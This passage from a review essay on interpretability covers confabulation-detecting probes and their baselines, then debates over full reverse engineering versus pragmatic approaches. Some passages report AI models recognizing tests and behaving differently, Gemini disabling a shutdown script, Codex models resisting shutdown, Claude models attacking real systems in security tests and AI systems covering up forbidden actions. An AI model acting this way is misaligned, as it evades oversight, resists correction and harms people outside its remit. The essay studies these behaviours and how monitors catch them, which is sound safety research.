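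Kossen and colleagues found an example in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where their probes for Llama-2-7B scored very high even in early layers. BioASQ was the only one of their datasets with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could score well by recognizing yes-or-no questions. Cavus and colleagues also got their highest AUROC, 0.974, on BioASQ, which may have a similar cause.

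The medical study has a larger problem of this kind. Its main results combine four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral, one of the medical models, got 57 percent of answers wrong on one set of exam questions but only 4.5 percent wrong on a set of automatically generated ones. A detector that recognized the dataset and knew nothing else would already do well. According to the study's own counts, it would reach the following AUROCs:

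| Model | Knowing only the dataset | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.86 |

When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested probes within a single exam dataset, the probes added very little for two of the three medical models, scoring only about 0.6 on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. Llama's probes scored 0.79 and 0.86 on the two exam datasets, so they did detect more than which dataset an example came from.

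### ConfabQA and its four baselines

Kazei designed the ConfabQA benchmark to measure what the activations add. It has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 488 about events around or after the end of the models' training data, and 153 about obscure older facts. Without the obscure questions, a probe could predict errors just by spotting questions about recent events.

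The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Four classifiers that don't use the activations serve as baselines. The first uses the words and word pairs in the question. The second uses simple measurements of the question, such as its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalized words. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds the question's intended difficulty. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best baseline.

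Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All the refusals were on the questions about recent events. The probe's results for this model were as follows:

| What the classifier predicts | Best prompt-only baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about recent events | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
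| The same, without recent events | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| The same, obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| The same, recent events only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The probe's accuracy is 82.4 percent, but a classifier that sees only the question and its expected difficulty gets 80.0 percent. Nearly all of the probe's success on these questions could therefore come from the prompt, rather than from a representation of whether the model knows the answer. A margin of 2 or 3 points may also mean little, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

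The activations add more when the task is to tell refusals from confabulations. The margin was 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, within the noise. When Llama didn't answer a question about recent events correctly, it nearly always refused, so there were few confabulations to compare.

This success does little to help detect confabulation, because readers can already tell a refusal from an answer. The probe also seems to detect how the reply will begin. Qwen's refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promotes most are all forms of "as". When Kazei pushed activations along that direction on 30 questions Qwen had got wrong, nearly all the new replies opened with typical refusal words, but only about 30 percent went on to refuse. Forcing the reply to start with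 such a word, without changing the activations, had about the same effect.

Catching confabulations requires separating right answers from wrong ones, and the results on this task depend on the model and the data. The probe for Qwen beat the best prompt-only baseline by 4.4 points on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, and by 9.6 points on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2 3B the margins were 24.9 and 21.3 points, and most of this advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals.

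Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a training stage that taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but incorrectly. That is plausible, but the two model families differ in many other ways.

The margins also depend on which model marks the answers. Qwen3-1.7B marked its own, and Gemini later re-marked them more strictly, using web searches. With the new labels, the probe's lead over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. These figures use only one of the four baselines, but they make the contrast between refusal and correctness on Qwen less secure. Kazei also found errors in some of the reference answers and many near-duplicate questions.

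Despite these problems, ConfabQA shows why the third premise should be tested separately. Of the studies here that trained detectors on activations, it is the only one to report a full set of prompt-only baselines.

### Why no confabulation feature turned up

Kazei searched for a confabulation feature in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents. One latent for the word "as" was active on every refusal and on 49 percent of wrong answers. Pushing the activations along this latent's direction made the model begin its response with a refusal word on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly.

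No comparable latent appeared for wrong answers. The latents most associated with them concerned topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. A likely explanation is that Qwen's refusals share a tone and an opening phrase, which a latent can represent, while its confabulations, such as naming the wrong director for a film or the wrong chancellor for West Germany, share little except that a fact is missing. A sparse autoencoder learns directions present in the activations, and a missing fact does not necessarily add one.

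Qwen's errors weren't apparent from its wording either. Its output wrongly named Jean-Pierre Jeunet as the director of Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Three Colors: Blue*, and it assigned its chosen tokens an average probability of about 95 percent.

This account fits a model that attempts an answer by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, so a detector could look for cases where its "can't answer" features were suppressed weakly or by mistake. For Qwen, the search covered only one layer and used an autoencoder that was trained on the base version of the model and captured about half of the variation in the activations. A confabulation feature could be in the part the autoencoder missed, or a combination of many latents could carry the signal.

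### New topics and new models

A detector trained on trivia may have learned which trivia topics a model is bad at, which would help with more trivia but not with medical advice. Kossen and colleagues tested this by training probes on all but one of their question sets and testing them on the one left out. They found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy beat probes trained to predict correctness by about 2 to 11 AUROC points, depending on the model. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to read because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Computing semantic entropy directly needs no training data and still did better than either kind of probe.

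Other detectors lost much of their advantage on new questions. *HalluSAE* beat HaloScope by 8.5 points on HaluEval, which supplied its training data, but by only 1.5 points on TriviaQA. In the medical study, a BioMistral probe trained on one set of exam questions scored 0.72 on that set and 0.61 on another. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.86 and 0.76.

Transfer between datasets can also be uneven. The neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, but those selected on BioASQ dropped from 0.969 on BioASQ to 0.626 on TriviaQA. With its original threshold, the BioASQ detector classified TriviaQA answers no better than guessing.

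Kazei measured how much better correctness probes did than always guessing the more common outcome, first on the question set each was trained on and then on the other two. Llama 3.2 3B's probe kept, on average, 81 percent of its lead over this baseline on the new sets. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse than the baseline on new sets, even though Gemma's had been the best of the three on its original set.

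The best results come from Obeso and colleagues, who trained probes on a wide range of long answers, including biographies, legal cases and requests for citations. Their linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.873 on medical conversations outside its training data, slightly higher than on its usual test set. It scored 0.864 on mathematics problems, although it had never trained on reasoning errors. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long ones. Variety in the training data seems to matter a lot, although the mathematics result also suggests that these probes respond to something more general than invented names.

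Their detectors also worked on answers from other models. When the researchers passed one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's detector, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of that detector's AUROC on its own model's answers.

This is encouraging for practical use, but it complicates the usual explanation of how such detectors work. The second model's activations can reflect only the text and what that model has learned about the subject, not whether the first model was guessing. These detectors may therefore largely measure how plausible a detail is, given what a model has learned. That plausibility need not depend on the state of the model that wrote the text. The detectors based on larger models did better, as one would expect if they were partly checking the text against stored facts. In that case, a detector might miss an error that its own model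 would also make.

### How many alarms would be right

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are, but the share of alarms that are right does. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are confabulated, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $a$ the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake, then

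$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 5 percent are confabulated. A detector that catches 90 percent of confabulations and gives false alarms on 10 percent of sound claims would flag 45 of the 50 confabulations and 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, would be right. If half the claims were confabulated, 90 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Half of the examples used to test HalluSAE were false answers, so its accuracy in that test is weak evidence of how it would do on a model that is usually right.

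Real detectors are less accurate than the one in the example. On long answers, the best detector from Obeso and colleagues catches about 70 percent of invented details at a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If 5 percent of details were invented, about 27 percent of its alarms would be right. Vankadaru and colleagues directly report the share of alarms that were right for Llama-3.1-8B, which got 21 percent of its medical questions wrong. When they set the detector to catch 90 percent of the errors, 41 percent of its alarms were right, which implies false alarms on about a third of the correct answers. If the model got only 5 percent of questions wrong and the detector caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, about one alarm in eight would be right.

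Whether this is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. In the invented example, a person who checked only the 140 flagged claims, instead of all 1,000, would find 45 of the 50 confabulations with much less work. An alarm that triggered a web search would be useful for the same reason. But if the system withheld every flagged claim, it would lose about two sound claims for each confabulation it stopped.

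Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers on SimpleQA, where the base rate of errors is much higher. Without a detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping the model whenever a token's score was too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

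None of the detector studies discussed here reports that a deployed model uses its method. Obeso and colleagues consider their own detector too unreliable for production.

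## What reviews conclude, and how much understanding to aim for

Confabulation detectors are fairly typical of interpretability as a whole. They do much better than chance, but researchers can't say exactly what the detectors respond to. Reviewers of the field have reached similarly mixed conclusions, and since December 2025 two of the companies that did most to build it have changed their teams' goals.

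### How reviewers divide the field

Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves wrote one of the first full reviews, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, in 2024. They examined the field technique by technique and asked what it could contribute to safety. They wanted clearer concepts, common standards and methods that would work on larger models. They also warned that understanding models better could help people make them more capable.

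Rai and colleagues, whose review first appeared in the same year, sorted the field by what a researcher wants to find out. Someone who already has a concept in mind, such as French, does a targeted study, and their example uses a probe. Someone who wants to know what a model represents without naming anything in advance does an open-ended study, and the example uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Neel Nanda and his team later drew much the same distinction, after disappointing experiments with SAEs, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They still value SAEs for discovering things nobody expected, but when there is a clear thing to study, they advise building a dataset for it.

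Rai and colleagues also discuss universality separately, meaning the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. Researchers worked out many circuits in toy models or very small ones. If those circuits are universal, we can learn something about current systems from them. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with each new model. The evidence so far is mixed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both seem to identify Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. But only some models decline questions about unfamiliar names, so the circuit behind Haiku's refusals can't be universal.

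*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) organises the field around what it cannot yet do. It breaks reverse engineering into three steps, each with open problems: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and many other places, so their list is about as close as the field has come to a joint statement. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) is more practical. As its title suggests, the plan is to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, change it, and use the change to improve the model.

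The three older reviews agree that the field needs better ways to test explanations. Reviewers differ more over what counts as a result. Rai and colleagues say the goal is to turn a network's computations into algorithms a person can read, yet they count any work that describes a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability. A probe's finding therefore qualifies even without evidence of a causal role, whereas Barez and colleagues require a feature to have one.

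A newcomer could still finish these reviews with too favourable an impression of the field, since a review organised by technique or task has no natural place for failures. Rai and colleagues mention doubts about scale and practical use, but none of their chapters covers findings that did not hold up. Some of the most awkward results also came later, in 2025, when researchers showed that SAEs find interpretable latents in networks with random weights and often do worse than simple baselines. Few of the published circuits come from the most capable models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

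*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recalls a similar problem in neuroscience, where research groups in a 2020 study obtained different results from the same brain scans and the same question. It proposes treating an interpretability explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternative explanations. Nobody has yet reviewed the well-known circuits of language models on that basis, and such a review would be useful.

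The field has also changed since the reviews appeared. *Open Problems* was published in a journal in September 2025. Within 15 months, two of its contributors, Nanda and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, had each announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer his team's main goal.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the older goal as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. This is the right goal only if several claims hold, and some of them are much better supported than others.

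One argument for interpretability is that testing can't show how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Hubinger and colleagues' experiment with a hidden trigger date makes this hard to dispute. The limits of testing are a good reason to look inside a model, but they don't mean we have to understand everything there.

The network must also consist of parts that people can understand. Nanda's team suspects that this is only partly true, and that networks combine some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think the field has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest. Cammarata is more hopeful, at least about neurons. But even in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, most of the sampled weights had no short description.

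Explanations of individual parts must also be combined. An attribution graph covers one token, while an AI agent may write tens of thousands, sampling each at random and calling outside tools along the way. Google DeepMind lists this among the reasons complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. It also lists self-repair, which makes ablation results harder to interpret, and the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries, which shows no sign of going away. Even very small networks can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lacked an interpretation.

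The argument for seeking full rather than partial understanding is that the part left unexplained could be the dangerous part. Nanda had given up hope of full reverse engineering by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. He thought that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be a great help, provided that other techniques filled the gaps.

How much the tool helps depends on what it misses. Suppose a harmful plan relies on one concept and stays active for five steps. If the tool's misses are random, it catches the concept at each step with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the chance of missing it all five times is $0.19^5$, or about 1 in 4,000. But if the tool can't detect a fixed tenth of the model's concepts, it misses the plan at least one time in ten, however long the plan lasts. Absorption in SAEs creates fixed blind spots like this, so defenders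 of the ambitious aim are right to worry about them. But a different method with different blind spots would also help, and might be much easier to get.

Finally, the work has to finish in time to be useful. Nanda's team wants research to be useful within about ten years. It also takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years, so it particularly values work that would help by then. Someone who expects decades of slow progress has less reason to give up on the larger goal. Automation could also change the schedule, since a language model can now annotate an attribution graph for a few cents, but the annotations are useful only if they are correct.

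### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think mechanistic interpretability starts from a mistake, because they see no reason to expect a model's reasoning to break down into steps a person could follow. They compare a large model to the weather or a human mind, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast by following each molecule. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice.

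They also make an argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably use it to build a far smaller model that did the same, and they can't. Geoffrey Hinton similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognize pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem long before.

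A rougher summary is possible, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think it would omit details that matter for safety. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and many of the risks arise in those cases.

This argument is stronger against a short explanation of an entire model than against a short explanation of one behaviour, which doesn't have to cover everything else the model can do. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also shows that short explanations don't always miss the unusual cases, although it came from a very small model.

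Understanding a whole model also doesn't require any one person to remember all of it. No programmer can recite the source code of an operating system, but programmers can look up the part they need to fix a fault. Researchers could use a vast, searchable description of a network in the same way, and AI systems could do much of the searching. This would work only if researchers could study one part without knowing all the others, and networks may not be divisible in that way. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a huge number of neurons for a single token, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

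Nanda's team replies differently and concedes much of the point. They would learn as much as they can from the legible structure and either ignore the messy heuristics or find a way to limit how much these can matter. Ignoring the heuristics would leave the problem of unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott raise unsolved, and although limiting their effect would solve it, the team offers no method for doing so.

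Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and find the returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers in 2021 found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT. On another dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to quite different sentences. Another example is from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

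Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models largely keep their behaviour when entire layers are removed, which they take as a sign that individual components matter less than their organization. That inference is weak, because self-repair can hide the loss of a component the model normally relies on.

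Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they know which larger quantities to measure, such as pressure and temperature. Researchers are still looking for the equivalents in language models, so the comparison with the weather is incomplete. A direction that steers a model towards honest answers is a candidate, but steering alone isn't enough to confirm that it is one.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

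The AI Frontiers essay appeared in May 2025. Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues announced their change of direction on 1 December, and their main example gives the essay some support. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was adjusting its behaviour to them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

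This was a success for work on a model's internals, so "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a verdict on interpretability as a whole. But it involved no reverse engineering. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it, despite years of effort on them. Nanda and his colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened.

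They conclude from cases like this that researchers should judge their methods on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal that can only be tested on future models. One example is finding a motive that another team has planted in a model. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researcher believe that the real goal had come closer.

By that standard, the team thinks it wasted much of 2024. It measured SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but it learned little from better scores about whether SAEs were useful. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear achievement, but no one knew how to interpret a smaller, nonzero error.

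The other half of the approach is to try the simplest method first. The team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time, and they never needed to look at its activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that instruction.

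A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. The base model was fairly good at this backtracking when it was given the "Wait", so perhaps training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, so they learned something important about what training does without tracing any circuits.

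The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal.

It regards reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it, but wants it to face the same tests as everything else. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. By the end of the month, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda.

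### Those who still want the whole mechanism

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and he thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Hendrycks also commented, thanking Nanda for changing course openly and calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

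Newton and Darwin are a biased sample of researchers who followed their curiosity, because those who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests pausing after about two weeks to check for signs of progress. Lindsey's team relaxes this rule. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real.

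Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, answered the post four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the ambitious programme is making progress because researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. He also values mechanistic understanding because it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only acting honest. This is a good answer to the claim that simple methods are enough, but it gives less support to the claim that complete understanding is feasible, since Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

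*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different complaint. It argues that interpretability research takes resources that prompting and other outside methods don't need, yet the pragmatic approach requires it to beat them on their own measures. Research that does so survives, whether or not it has led to any understanding. The post says natural language autoencoders fail both as practical tools and as a way to understand models, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be false. That overstates the practical failure, since the method helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues diagnose real faults in Claude Opus 4.6, but the criticism of what the method explains is fair.

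### Anthropic's turn to unspoken reasoning

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that developers have monitored models by reading what they write, including their reasoning, and this may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

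This complicates Google DeepMind's advice but doesn't contradict it. Reading Gemini's written reasoning explained its resistance to shutdown only because that reasoning included the cause. If a model leaves the cause out, this simplest method fails, and the pragmatic approach is then to try something more complicated, such as a monitor that reads activations.

Such a monitor would look for something rarer than confabulation, so false alarms would be an even bigger problem. If one conversation in 1,000 contained misconduct that the model didn't mention, and a monitor caught 90 percent of these but also flagged 1 percent of the rest, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

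The team's other main task is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Claude models have attacked real people's systems during cybersecurity tests, and AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated four of the cybersecurity incidents and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Outputs alone can't always show whether a model believed its target was real, because it might type the same commands if it thought the target was a simulation.

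To explain a single incident, an investigator only needs to identify the factor that made the difference, not account for the whole network. The investigator can often check that explanation, for instance by changing the factor and running the model again or, as with Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, by looking at the training data.

Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models represent and use information, and on how training in one setting affects behaviour in others. It now studies these questions at several levels of abstraction, and no longer mainly by breaking a network into its smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott had asked for something close to this, but for different reasons. They argued that a full account of the mechanism was probably impossible, whereas Lindsey points to the problems that current models are already causing.
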